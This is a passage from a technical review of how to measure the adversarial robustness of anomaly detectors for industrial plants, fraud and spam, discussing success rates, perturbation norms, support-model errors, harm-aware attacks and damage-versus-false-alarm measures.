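The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers recommend the 1D-CNN because it has the higher F1 score and ER. They say it is robust because dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made its boundary smoother. The two networks also differ in size and design, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

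### Success rates favour the other detector

The paper doesn't compare the attack's success rates, but they can be calculated from its counts. The attack got 75% of the anomalies past the 1D-CNN and 66% past the LSTM. Counting only the samples kept as truly adversarial, the rates are 64% and 60%. Either way, the LSTM withstood a larger share of the attacks, although its ER is only about half the 1D-CNN's.

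Both results can be correct. Half of the LSTM's truly adversarial samples have a relative size of 0.601 or less, and that half makes up 30% of all the anomalies attacked. For the 1D-CNN, the corresponding half makes up 32% and has a relative size of 1.110 or less. An intruder who can make only small changes therefore probably does better against the LSTM, while one who can use the whole budget does better against the 1D-CNN. The curves of detection rate against budget seem to cross, as they did for the two invented detectors earlier.

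A median over all 4,000,000 anomalies would be a fairer summary than a median over only the successes. If failed and neutralised attacks count as larger than any success, that median is the 79th percentile of the kept values for the 1D-CNN and the 84th percentile for the LSTM. Anyone with the individual results can look up both values.

The researchers attacked the same number of anomalies for both detectors, so they probably included some that a detector had already missed. Such a sample needs no alteration, so if the counts include it, it adds a success to the attack's total and a relative size of 0 to ER. This may have lowered the LSTM's ER more, since the LSTM was less accurate to begin with.

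Neighbouring samples must also share most of their records, because the test data contain only about 4.25 million records and there are 4 million samples of five records each. The attack altered each sample separately, so the same record can have different values in each of the five samples that include it. A real intruder can send only one version of each record, and that version has to work in all five samples. The success rates against both detectors are therefore probably higher than an intruder would achieve against a running plant.

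### How far the attack could move a sample

If all 260 inputs move by 0.005, a single step has an L2 size of 0.005 × √260, or about 0.081. The median CLEVER score, an estimated lower bound on the distance to evasion, is only 0.046 for the 1D-CNN and 0.023 for the LSTM. If the true distances are close to these estimates, the first step overshoots by a factor of 1.8 for the 1D-CNN and 3.5 for the LSTM. The true distances may be much larger, so this doesn't prove that the attack overshot. Repeating it with smaller steps would show whether it did.

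The 1D-CNN is about twice as robust by both CLEVER score and ER. This is some evidence that it has a wider margin around the original samples, even though attacks eventually succeed on more of them.

The 1D-CNN's median relative size of 1.11 is hard to reconcile with the 100-step limit. Under that limit, no feature can move by more than 0.5, so a perturbation's L2 size can't exceed about 8.1. A median of 1.11 therefore requires at least half of the kept samples to have an original size of 7.3 or less. But the researchers had rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so the root-mean-square size of a training sample is about √260, or 16.1. For an original that large, the relative size could not exceed 0.5.

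At least half of the samples used to calculate the 1.110 therefore started unusually close to the training mean, possibly because a few extreme anomalies inflated the standard deviations and left most other samples near the mean after rescaling. The mean also doesn't represent normal operation, because most of the training data are anomalies. Dividing by the distance from it therefore doesn't express the change relative to how abnormal the sample was, so "111% of the original sample" has no clear physical meaning. Also reporting the absolute perturbation in standard deviations would avoid this problem.

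### Why filtering lowers the average

Perales Gómez and colleagues treat the doubled robustness they measure without the filter as an overestimate. But an attacker whose sample has become harmless hasn't succeeded yet, and may need to change it further to evade the detector and still do damage.

Suppose an attack finds the smallest evading perturbation for each of three samples, and the third sample loses its effect:

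| Sample | Smallest evading perturbation | Still harmful? | Smallest perturbation that evades and stays harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | No | 9 |

The unfiltered mean is (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3. Filtering removes the third sample and lowers the mean to 1.5. A harm-aware attack, which keeps searching until a sample both evades the detector and passes the harm check, gives a mean of (1 + 2 + 9) / 3 = 4. If each original has a size of 10, the three ER figures are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.40.

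Filtering thus moves the average away from the average harmful evasion distance, which can't be lower than the unfiltered average over the same samples. Filtering for harm has the same weakness as filtering for validity in FraudBench, because both reject the one sample that the attack returned without looking for a better one.

This can reverse a ranking. If the same three samples evade a second detector at sizes 1, 2 and 3, and all are still harmful, its filtered mean is 2, which beats the 1.5 of the table's detector. Yet that detector is just as hard to evade on the first two samples and three times as hard on the third.

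An evaluator without a harm-aware attack can still use the neutralised sample. If its smallest evading perturbation really is 6, its harmful evasion distance is at least 6, so the mean for the detector in the table is at least 3. The median is 2 regardless of the exact distance.

*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes how intruders who feed false measurements to a power grid's control system face a similar conflict between evading detection and doing harm.

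### How often the support models are wrong

On unaltered data, the random forest's F1 score was 0.844 and XGBoost's was 0.781, both well below the detectors' scores. The F1 score doesn't distinguish between a support model that labels harmful samples normal, and so votes to remove truly adversarial samples, and one that labels normal samples anomalous, and so votes to keep neutralised ones.

The researchers tested the support models on equal numbers of normal and anomalous samples, in which case

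F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

where r is the share of anomalies that the model recognises and f is the share of normal samples that it wrongly flags. Very different combinations produce the same score:

| If the model's mistakes are | Random forest (0.844) | XGBoost (0.781) |
|---|---|---|
| All on anomalies | Calls 27% of anomalies normal | Calls 36% of anomalies normal |
| All on normal samples | Flags 37% of normal samples | Flags 56% of normal samples |
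| Equally common on both | Wrong on 16% of each | Wrong on 22% of each |

At the rates in the last row, both models would call 3% of harmful samples and 66% of neutralised samples normal if they made their mistakes independently. The filter would then remove few harmful samples but leave in a third of the neutralised ones. Both models consist of trees trained on the same data, though, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the filter would remove 16% of the harmful samples and 78% of the neutralised ones.

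These rates are for ordinary samples. An attack that stops as soon as a sample evades detection leaves that sample close to the detector's boundary, where other models may also be less accurate. Perales Gómez and colleagues call the choice of support models the most critical limitation of their method, because researchers who choose different ones can get different robustness figures for the same detector.

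The plant could also use the support models as detectors, since between them they flagged 85% of the altered anomalies that evaded the 1D-CNN. If it had raised an alarm whenever any of the three models flagged a sample, it would have missed 12% of the altered anomalies instead of 75%. But if XGBoost flags 22% of normal samples, operators would soon ignore the alarm. An intruder who knew about the support models would also attack all three models at once.

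### Perturbations that fool every model

When the detector and the support models all classify a sample as normal, the sample may really be normal, or the perturbation may have caused every model to misclassify it. Researchers call the second case transfer, and it leads the evaluator to discard the samples that are hardest for any model to detect.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* notes that models trained on similar data tend to divide the input space in similar ways, so attacks could plausibly transfer between neural networks and tree models. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* altered network records to fool a neural network and then tried them on other detectors. Three of the attacks had median success rates between 82% and 88%, and two others averaged about 50%.

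*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) reported an early test with a random forest. It searched for changes to a loan application that would flip a neural network's decision, and 86.1% of the changes it found also flipped the decision of a forest trained on the same data. The changes were meant to explain the decision to the customer, so some might actually make the customer a better risk. Agreement between the two models can't show which changes do so, and an evaluator who relies on support models has the same problem.

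Other studies found much less transfer. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026), software learned to disguise port scans, which intruders use to look for ways into a network. A strategy trained against a 1D-CNN evaded XGBoost 65.0% of the time, but one trained against a different neural network evaded it only 0.4% of the time. The reason for the gap is unclear because each figure comes from a single trained strategy and the two had access to different information about the features.

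*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found tree models very hard to fool even when the attack targeted them directly. A search that needs only the model's outputs cut a 1D-CNN's detection rate to between 7.1% and 31.5%, depending on the training run. Under a search designed for trees, with a budget of 0.2, a random forest and XGBoost each still caught 99.7% of the altered traffic. The researchers hadn't expected this, so they also used an exact solver, which found 55 evasions across all the runs and left 49 cases undecided.

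If support models are this hard to fool, then a sample they all classify as normal is good evidence that the sample really has changed class. But a forest that keeps flagging nearly every altered attack might also flag those that have become harmless, just as the perturbation-resistant digit classifiers kept the original label when the digit had really changed.

The type of attack also affects how often it fools the support models. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that a single-step attack on a neural network fooled a random forest more often than a many-step attack did. The suggested explanation is that many small steps fit the peculiarities of the attacked network, whereas one large step follows a direction that also works on other models. If this is right, the 100-step attack on the chemical plant may have fooled the support models less often than a single-step attack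 would have.

Transfer rates vary too much, from under 1% to over 80%, for an evaluator to use one from another study. A better approach is to collect altered samples known to be harmful, for instance from a simulator, and count how many the support models classify as normal.

### Correcting for the support models' mistakes

Once the evaluator knows the support models' error rates, a short calculation can correct the share of neutralised samples. Suppose the models flag 15% of the evading samples as neutralised, as they did for the 1D-CNN. Suppose also that tests on samples with known effects show that the models catch 80% of the neutralised samples and wrongly flag 10% of the harmful ones. (These two rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for the chemical plant.) Then

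true share = (flagged share − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate) = (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 7%

Only about half as many samples are neutralised as the support models suggest. For 1,000 evading samples, the breakdown is:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralised | 57 | 14 | 71 |
| Still harmful | 93 | 836 | 929 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

More than 60% of the removed samples are still harmful, even though the support models are fairly accurate. Harmful samples are so much more common here that the 10% removed by mistake outnumber the 80% of neutralised samples removed correctly. With the same error rates, the 10% of samples removed for the LSTM could all be mistakes. Correcting for these errors would raise the joint success rate from 64% to about 70% for the 1D-CNN and from 60% to about 66% for the LSTM.

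The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model grades another system's answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the judge's two error rates. Support models present the same statistical problem because they are also imperfect judges, used on far more cases than anyone could check by hand.

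The corrected share is sensitive to the wrong-flag rate. With 15% of samples flagged and a catch rate of 80%, it varies as follows:

| Harmful samples wrongly flagged | 2% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected share of neutralised samples | 17% | 13% | 7% | 2% |

If an evaluator tests 100 harmful samples and 10 are wrongly flagged, the evaluator can conclude only that the true wrong-flag rate is between about 5.5% and 17%. The corrected share could then be anything from zero to 13%, even if the catch rate is known exactly. If the wrong-flag rate exceeds the flagged share, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that compared peer reviews, and set negative results to zero. It also repeatedly resampled both the reviewed papers and the judge's test results, so that its error bars reflected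 uncertainty from both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If support models flag 55% of neutralised samples and 45% of harmful ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the result by ten percentage points.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all samples, which is doubtful because a heavily altered sample is probably harder to judge than one that has hardly changed. The test samples should therefore come from the same attack as the samples being corrected, with a similar range of perturbation sizes. Each detector also needs its own test samples, unless there is good reason to think the support models err equally often for each detector. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation, so an evaluator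 could run a few hundred altered samples through it and leave the remaining millions to the support models.

Even a perfect correction gives only the number of neutralised samples, without identifying them. That number can be used to correct a success rate, but correcting ER requires knowing which samples to keep in the average.

### Repairing neutralised samples

In 2023, Perales Gómez and colleagues introduced VAASI, an attack that checks whether a sample is still anomalous. When a sample appears to have become normal, VAASI alters it again until it looks abnormal. They tested it on WADI, a water distribution testbed with reservoirs and consumer tanks. The data cover 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks, one of which shut the valves to consumers for 14 minutes.

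VAASI uses SHAP to estimate how much each input contributes to the detector's "abnormal" classification, then selects roughly the top tenth. It changes the continuous inputs among them with PGD, a standard gradient attack. For on-off settings, such as those of pumps and valves, it copies the values from a similar sample of normal operation.

A random forest with ten trees then classifies the result. If the forest classifies it as normal, VAASI searches each tree for the conditions that lead to "abnormal" with the least change, and alters the sample so that at least six of the ten trees classify it as abnormal. In one example, this meant lowering a single pressure value from 4.15 to 2.65.

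The copying step may cause much of the damage that the repair has to undo. If an attack shuts valves, those valves are likely to be among the inputs that make the sample look abnormal. Copying their settings from normal operation opens them again.

These are the main results for the attack samples, using an LSTM as the detector:

| Attack | Evading samples, L2 | Average error, L2 | Evading samples, L∞ | Average error, L∞ |
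|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a limit of 0.1 | 3.35% | 0.087 | 66.80% | 1.844 |
| PGD with a limit of 1.0 | 49.5% | 0.721 | 92% | 17.574 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 86.25% | 0.823 | 23.34% | 0.027 |
| VAASI | 62.25% | 0.028 | 85.80% | 0.205 |

Perales Gómez and colleagues conclude that VAASI offers the best balance between the number of evading samples and how much those samples differ from the originals. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because VAASI had a perturbation limit of 4, while plain PGD had at most 1. With 50 steps of 0.05, though, VAASI's gradient attack could use only 2.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only 10 iterations to save time. The researchers also describe no harm check for the other attacks, so those totals may include samples that VAASI would have repaired.

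The errors seem to be in different units. Each sample has 480 inputs (96 features at five time steps). If no input can move by more than 1, plain PGD's error of 17.574 can't be an average change per input, but it can be an L2 size, which has a maximum of √480, or 21.9. VAASI's error of 0.205 is too small to be an L2 size, because moving a tenth of the inputs by a single step of 0.05 already gives an L2 size of 0.35. It fits an average change per input, which could be at most 0.25 for VAASI's gradient attack. Measured as an L2 size, VAASI's error could be as large as 17, about the same as plain PGD's, so its apparent advantage may not be real.

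A more basic problem is that VAASI takes its repair rules from the same forest that it uses to check the repaired samples. A repaired sample passes because VAASI changed it to meet those rules, whether or not it would harm the plant. The repair is in effect an adversarial attack on the forest, since it looks for a small change that turns "normal" into "abnormal". Suppose the forest classifies a sample as abnormal when a valve is less than 95% open, and VAASI has opened that valve completely. Setting the valve to 94% would change the classification to abnormal, but the district would still have almost all of its water.

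The forest's F1 score of 0.969 is weak evidence that it can judge altered samples correctly. The researchers divided the attack data into 20 parts, trained the forest on the first 80% of each part, and tested it on the rest. Most of the test samples therefore probably continue an attack the forest had already seen, which makes them much easier to judge than samples an algorithm has altered.

The repair might also cause the detector to flag the sample again, because it makes the sample look more abnormal. The paper doesn't describe testing repaired samples on the detector. The share of samples that evaded the detector was 83.62% after the gradient attack and 85.80% in the final results, so the researchers probably recounted later, but it isn't clear whether this was before or after the repair. They also don't report how many samples needed repair.

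An evaluator using this approach should run the detector again on every repaired sample and use something other than the forest to judge whether the sample is still harmful. A second forest trained on the same data would make many of the same mistakes, so simulating a random selection of the repaired samples would be more convincing. If the evaluator knows which valve does the damage, it is simpler to keep that valve shut throughout the attack so that no samples need repair.

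## Measuring the harm an undetected attacker can do

Evaluators who measure perturbation size or success rate need to check separately that the altered samples still do harm. If they can model the plant, they can instead measure the most damage an attacker could do without setting off the alarm. This approach needs no separate check, because a sample that the alteration has made harmless would never be the attacker's best result. Perturbation size then matters only where it affects the damage or the alarm.

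### Damage against false alarms

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume a white-box attacker who adapts to any threshold the operator picks. This attacker is never caught, so the detection rate is zero at every setting and can't distinguish a good detector from a bad one. But to stay hidden, the attacker has to forge readings that closely follow the plant's normal physics, and a lower threshold leaves less room to deviate.

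They therefore plot the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause in a variable that matters for safety, such as the acidity of the water, against the expected time between false alarms. Each threshold gives one point, and the better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

To compute the deviation, the evaluator needs to know how the detector uses its residual r, the difference between the reading it receives and the reading ŷ it predicted. A memoryless detector raises an alarm whenever |r| exceeds a threshold τ. A cumulative detector (CUSUM) keeps a running total S:

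S(next) = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold τ. The allowance δ keeps the total near zero in normal operation. The most extreme readings that avoid an alarm are then

memoryless: ŷ ± τ at every step

cumulative: ŷ ± (τ + δ − S), which shrinks to ŷ ± δ once S has reached τ

The other axis is the average time between false alarms. To measure it, the evaluator runs the detector on a period of normal operation and divides the length of that period by the number of false alarms. Urbina and colleagues prefer this to a false-alarm rate because the same rate produces more frequent false alarms when the detector makes decisions more often. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that decides every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while one that decides every minute raises one about every 17 hours.

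Some researchers calculate the threshold instead of counting alarms. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) set two detectors to average 20 time steps between false alarms, using formulas that assume independent, normally distributed residuals. Counting is safer if a plant's residuals don't fit that assumption.

### A falsified water level

Suppose a controller fills a tank and closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker who makes the sensor report a level 0.3 m too low can make the tank overflow. These levels come from the testbed that Urbina and colleagues used, but the detector settings below are invented.

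The example assumes that the detector predicts the next level by adding the rise expected from the flow to the last reported level. If a false reading goes undetected, the next prediction starts from that false level, so a further error can also go undetected.

The memoryless detector tolerates 0.05 m per step. The cumulative detector has an allowance of 0.01 m per step and an alarm level of 0.06 m.

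| Step | Memoryless: error added | Memoryless: total error | Cumulative: error added | Cumulative: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.07 m | 0.07 m |
| 2 | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.01 m | 0.08 m |
| 3 | 0.05 m | 0.15 m | 0.01 m | 0.09 m |
| 10 | 0.05 m | 0.50 m | 0.01 m | 0.16 m |

After n steps, the total error is 0.05n m for the memoryless detector and 0.06 + 0.01n m for the cumulative one. An overflow requires an error of 0.3 m, which the attacker reaches in 6 steps against the memoryless detector and 24 against the cumulative one. Memory therefore gives the operator more time, but the error still grows without limit.

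The result would be very different if the prediction ignored the readings and came only from the measured flows. The memoryless detector would then compare each false reading with an estimate that the false readings had not affected, and the total error could never exceed 0.05 m. However, small errors in the flows add up, so without correction the estimate drifts away from the tank's actual level and causes false alarms. Any report of a damage figure should therefore include how the detector makes its predictions.

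### What the experiments found

Urbina and colleagues tried the measure on a room-sized water treatment plant, recordings from a working water utility, and a simulated power grid. They needed all three because recordings from a real plant give the most realistic false alarms, but only a simulation lets the evaluator try any attack.

On the treatment plant, the cumulative test caught every crude attack tried against the acidity control. But a careful attacker could push the pH below 5, where acid damages membranes and pipes, without raising an alarm. This took under three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the process, and more than five with the best nonlinear model. So a detector with a perfect detection rate on ordinary attacks can still let an attacker reach damaging acidity within minutes.

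They also attacked the level of a tank. The cumulative detector prevented a spill at a setting that averaged about 170 minutes between false alarms, while the memoryless one prevented it only at thresholds so low that false alarms were constant. But the 170-minute figure comes from eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one to 13 hours.

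The scale of the tank results is also unclear. The plot labels the deviation in metres per second, but the text treats it as total metres. The paper gives the allowance as 0.002 without a unit. If that means metres per one-second step, then by the formula above an attacker could gain 0.3 m in two and a half minutes, and the attacks lasted 40 minutes on average. Either something else limited the attacker or the unit is different. The cumulative detector's advantage doesn't depend on this, but the numbers are too uncertain for an engineer to reuse.

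The utility's network had more than 100 controllers. The researchers could not attack it, so they calculated what an attacker could have forged in ten minutes. The cumulative test again allowed less deviation. Using a second, closely correlated signal to help predict the first reduced the deviation further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

In the simulated grid, the attacker manipulated the generator controls instead of the readings. The memoryless test did better only at thresholds that produced a false alarm every two or three seconds. The harm also depended heavily on the controller. A controller that reacts only to the current error left the grid's frequency permanently wrong. One that also reacts to the accumulated error brought it back to 60 Hz, but the temporary deviation could still be large. A sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can wreck equipment, so an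 evaluator should report the largest deviation during the attack as well as the deviation at the end. Because the detector was the same in both cases, the deviations depend on the whole plant and may not carry over to another plant with the same detector.

Evaluators also have to state which devices the attacker controls, because an intruder who controls every sensor and actuator can feed the detector exactly the data it predicts while doing unlimited damage.

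### Whether memory always helps

Mathematical work supports the finding that detectors with memory limit hidden attacks better. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calculated upper bounds on how far a hidden attack could push the controller's estimate of the plant from the truth. With two measured outputs and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the bound was at least twice as high for a memoryless test as for CUSUM. The actual damage under the two tests could differ by more or less than the bounds do.

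But a cumulative detector can miss a large, brief change. In the water example, it tolerated 0.07 m in the first step, more than the memoryless detector did. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos computed the attack that moves a simulated mass on a spring furthest from its resting point without triggering CUSUM. A memoryless threshold would have caught their most damaging attack after 2.3 seconds. It would have missed a somewhat less damaging one, so running both tests wouldn't stop the attacker entirely.

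In attacks lasting up to three seconds, an exponentially growing error, which researchers had considered one of the most effective attacks, did as much damage as the computed attacks. Over longer periods, the computed attacks did far more. An evaluator who tests only short attacks, or only one shape of attack, may therefore badly underestimate the damage. However, Gualandi and colleagues assumed no measurement noise and set the allowance to zero, so their results give no information about false alarms.

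Detectors with memory also differ in how they use past residuals. MEWMA, for example, averages the residuals with the most weight on recent ones. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) points out that if an attack makes the residuals smaller than usual, MEWMA's score goes down, so the attacked sensor appears more normal than a genuine one.

### Other limits on stealth

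Harm can also be a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a tank overheats. Random disturbances occasionally push a plant out of its safe range even without an attack, so Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018), in *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, measure the probability of leaving it:

impact = highest probability, over all critical variables and time steps, that a variable is outside its safe range

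The attacker maximises the harm while keeping the residuals statistically close to normal, meaning that the KL divergence between the attacked and normal residuals, averaged over the time steps, stays below a limit ε. The calculation doesn't depend on a particular detector, so an operator can use it before buying one. However, ε doesn't translate directly into hours between false alarms, and a given detector may catch an attack that meets the limit.

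They applied this to a simulated chemical process with two unprotected network links, where the harm was a tank temperature outside its range. One link was more urgent to protect against attacks that block signals, and the other against attacks that replay old readings or inject false ones. An operator who tested only one kind of attack could therefore have protected the wrong link. On the second link, replaying old readings was as dangerous as injecting false ones with knowledge of the whole system.

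Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, review two decades of such measures, many of which assume a white-box attacker. They pair an attack's impact with the number of sensors and actuators the attacker has to take over, reasoning that attacks needing fewer are more likely. Engineers can also tune a detector to minimise the damage hidden attacks can do to the plant, rather than to detect as many attacks as possible, as *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) does.

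### A test on learned detectors

Most of this work concerns detectors with a simple formula, for which the evaluator can calculate the worst forged reading. For a neural network, the evaluator usually has to search for an attack, and the damage from the attack found is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, tested five learned detectors for car networks, along with two simpler monitors. In their simulation, an attacker falsifies the reading of a car's position in its lane while the car steers itself at 20 km/h. The attack counts as a success only if

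highest alarm rate of any detector ≤ 3%, and largest sideways deviation ≥ 0.9 m

The second condition means the car has left its lane. The attack moved it 1.25 m off course and kept it out of the lane for 9.2 seconds. With every detector set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, none raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time, compared with 66% to 100% for cruder attacks.

The simulation runs at a thousand steps a second, so a monitor that decides at every step with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise ten false alarms a second, which no car could act on. A usable system would have to combine alarms over time, and it might then notice this attack, because over the attack's 9.6 seconds a 1% rate gives 96 alarms and a 2.4% rate gives 230. But the detectors had never seen this manoeuvre, so some of the extra alarms might have occurred without any attack. Plotting the deviation against the time between usable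 alarms, as Urbina and colleagues suggest, would show how much protection these detectors offer.

### The cheapest way past a spam filter

Spam and fraud have no water level to measure, but evading a detector still costs the attacker something. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, start from the attacker's ideal sample, for instance the email that sells a product best, and put a price on every departure from it. The minimal adversarial cost is the price of the cheapest sample that the filter lets through:

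minimal adversarial cost = min a(x), over all x that the detector calls normal

In the version they study most, the cost is a(x) = Σ aᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢ*|, where x* is the ideal sample and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1, this is the L1 norm. Unequal costs can change which evasion is best. Suppose the attacker has to lower a score by 10. One feature lowers it by 5 per unit and costs $10 per unit to change, and another lowers it by 2 per unit and costs $1 per unit. The smallest perturbation changes the first feature by 2 units and costs $20, but changing the second by 5 units instead costs only $5.

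The penalty for changing a sample can include lost effectiveness, so removing the product's name from an advertisement should carry a larger penalty than removing most other words. This partly deals with neutralised samples, because an email that no longer sells anything receives a high penalty, but such an email still counts as an evasion unless the evaluator makes the penalty infinite.

Lowd and Meek tested two spam filters by letting an attacker add or disguise words, and counted each word changed. With a vocabulary of 23,000 words, evasion took a median of 23 changes for one filter and 10 for the other. The number of changes was within 17% of the true minimum in more than half of the runs and never more than 50% above it. Finding these changes took a median of 261,000 test emails for the first filter and 119,000 for the second. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words raised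 the medians to 34 and 12 changes but cut the number of test emails by about nine-tenths. A complete measure of the attacker's effort would also count the test emails.

These medians leave out runs in which the attacker never got started, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other, just as empirical robustness leaves out failed attacks. The search's guarantees apply to filters that add up weighted features, and *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends them to a broader class.

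### Attackers who want a profit

A cheap evasion isn't worth much if the fraud itself is small. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, distinguish an attacker with a fixed budget from one who attacks only when it pays:

utility = gain from the altered sample − cost of the alteration

The second attacker goes ahead if the utility reaches some minimum, and so will spend more on a $2,000 fraud than on a $200 one. An invented example with two detectors shows the difference:

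| Fraud | Gain | Cost of evading A | Cost of evading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $100 |
| 2 | $200 | $50 | $300 |
| 3 | $150 | $50 | $300 |
| 4 | $100 | $50 | $300 |

An attacker with a budget of $100 per fraud makes a profit of $300 against A and $1,900 against B, even though B looks much more robust when we count how many of the four frauds get through (three for A and one for B). The bank loses the attacker's gain before subtracting what the attacker spent, which is $450 with A and $2,000 with B. The bank probably cares most about this loss.

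Kireev and colleagues measured attackers' profits on the online-payment data that FraudBench also uses. Successful attacks earned an average of about $10 to $125, depending on the model. On home-loan data, they found that training a model to resist attackers with a fixed budget could increase a profit-seeking attacker's earnings, because such training protects small and large loans equally. Training that gave more protection to valuable targets worked against both fixed-budget and profit-seeking attackers.

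They also include a simple baseline that other evaluations could copy, a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. The attacks under study can't affect its output, so a defence is worth having only if it is more accurate than this model. Ignoring those features reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payment data, but only from 77.5% to 77.3% on data about Twitter bots, where there was therefore no reason to build a more sophisticated defence.

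Kireev and colleagues choose not to require that an altered sample keep its true class. In their view, an attacker who gets what they want within their budget is a threat whatever the sample has become. That is reasonable if the gain reflects what the altered sample actually achieves, because a neutralised fraud then earns nothing and no sensible attacker would pay for it. But their main experiments hold the gain constant no matter how much the attacker changes the sample, so a neutralised fraud would still earn the full amount. They report that letting the gain vary made little difference on their data, but it could matter a great deal in an industrial plant, where reopening a valve ends the attack.

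### What the evaluator has to know

The damage measure requires a model of how the plant responds to false readings or commands, and a decision about which deviation counts as harm. Without the model, an evaluator can still use the detector's formula to work out how far a reading can drift, as in the water example. An engineer who knows the plant may be able to judge whether a drift of 0.16 m matters. An office network may have no plant to model, but Urbina and colleagues allow any measure of harm. One candidate is the amount of data an intruder could copy in a day without raising an alarm.

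Cost measures require a price for each change, but the defender rarely knows what a stolen account or a forged document costs a criminal. Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound on each price is enough, because a detector that withstands attackers who pay those prices also withstands attackers who pay more. If the prices are guesses, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with prices several times higher and lower, and to trust a ranking only if it stays the same.

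Some evaluators will have neither a plant model nor believable prices, as is probably usual when testing a detector on a public dataset. For them, the share of samples that evade the detector and pass a harm check is a better measure than a figure based on invented prices, which would seem more precise than it is.

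## Comparing detectors and reporting the result

Two robustness figures can differ for reasons unrelated to the detectors. FraudBench's ranking of fraud detectors changed with its treatment of invalid samples, and the order of the two networks on the simulated chemical plant depended on whether one compared perturbation sizes or success rates. The scale of the features, the norm, the alarm threshold and the handling of failed attacks can also change a comparison.

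### Units and the position of zero

Any measure that divides by the size of the original input, such as empirical robustness (ER), depends on where zero lies on the scale. An attacker who raises a temperature reading from 20 to 22 °C changes it by 10%, but the same change is only 0.7% in kelvin. If the detector's software standardises the reading with a training mean of 19 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the value goes from 0.5 to 1.5, a change of 200%. Neither 0 °C nor the training mean has any special meaning for an attacker.

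Using the same originals for both detectors doesn't solve the problem. For example, evading detector A might take a change of 1 degree for an original at 20 °C and 4 degrees for one at 25 °C, while evading detector B takes 2 degrees for each.

| Average change | Detector A | Detector B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| In degrees | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |
| Relative, in Celsius | 10.5% | 9.0% | A |
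| Relative, in kelvin | 0.84% | 0.68% | A |
| Relative, standardised | 83% | 117% | B |

The standardised row differs because the first original is close to the training mean. Standardising moves that mean to zero, so the original's size becomes small and dividing by it inflates any change. Absolute changes avoid this because shifting the zero point doesn't affect the difference between two values.

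Absolute changes still depend on the unit. If a pressure sensor ranged from 0 to 10 bar in training with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, a change of 0.1 equals 1 bar if the data were scaled to the range from 0 to 1, but 0.05 bar if they were standardised. On a logarithmic scale, a fixed step multiplies a feature instead of adding to it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* converts its budgets for network traffic back into raw units. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.9, but the factor is below 1.4 for a quarter of the features and above 2.8 for another quarter.

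The evaluator should therefore measure every perturbation on one common scale, such as standard deviations of normal data, and give a few examples in physical units. The detectors don't have to use that scale internally. Röchner and colleagues point out that common ways of rescaling data can suppress the extreme values that many detectors rely on, so requiring the same preprocessing for every detector could put some of them at a disadvantage.

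### Norms and the number of features

If an attacker may move each of d features by up to ε, the L2 size of the perturbation can reach ε·√d. For example, one detector for a plant might read 52 features at a single moment, while another reads the same features over five time steps, or 260 values in total. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the L2 size can reach 0.72 for the first detector and 1.61 for the second, so their average L2 sizes aren't comparable.

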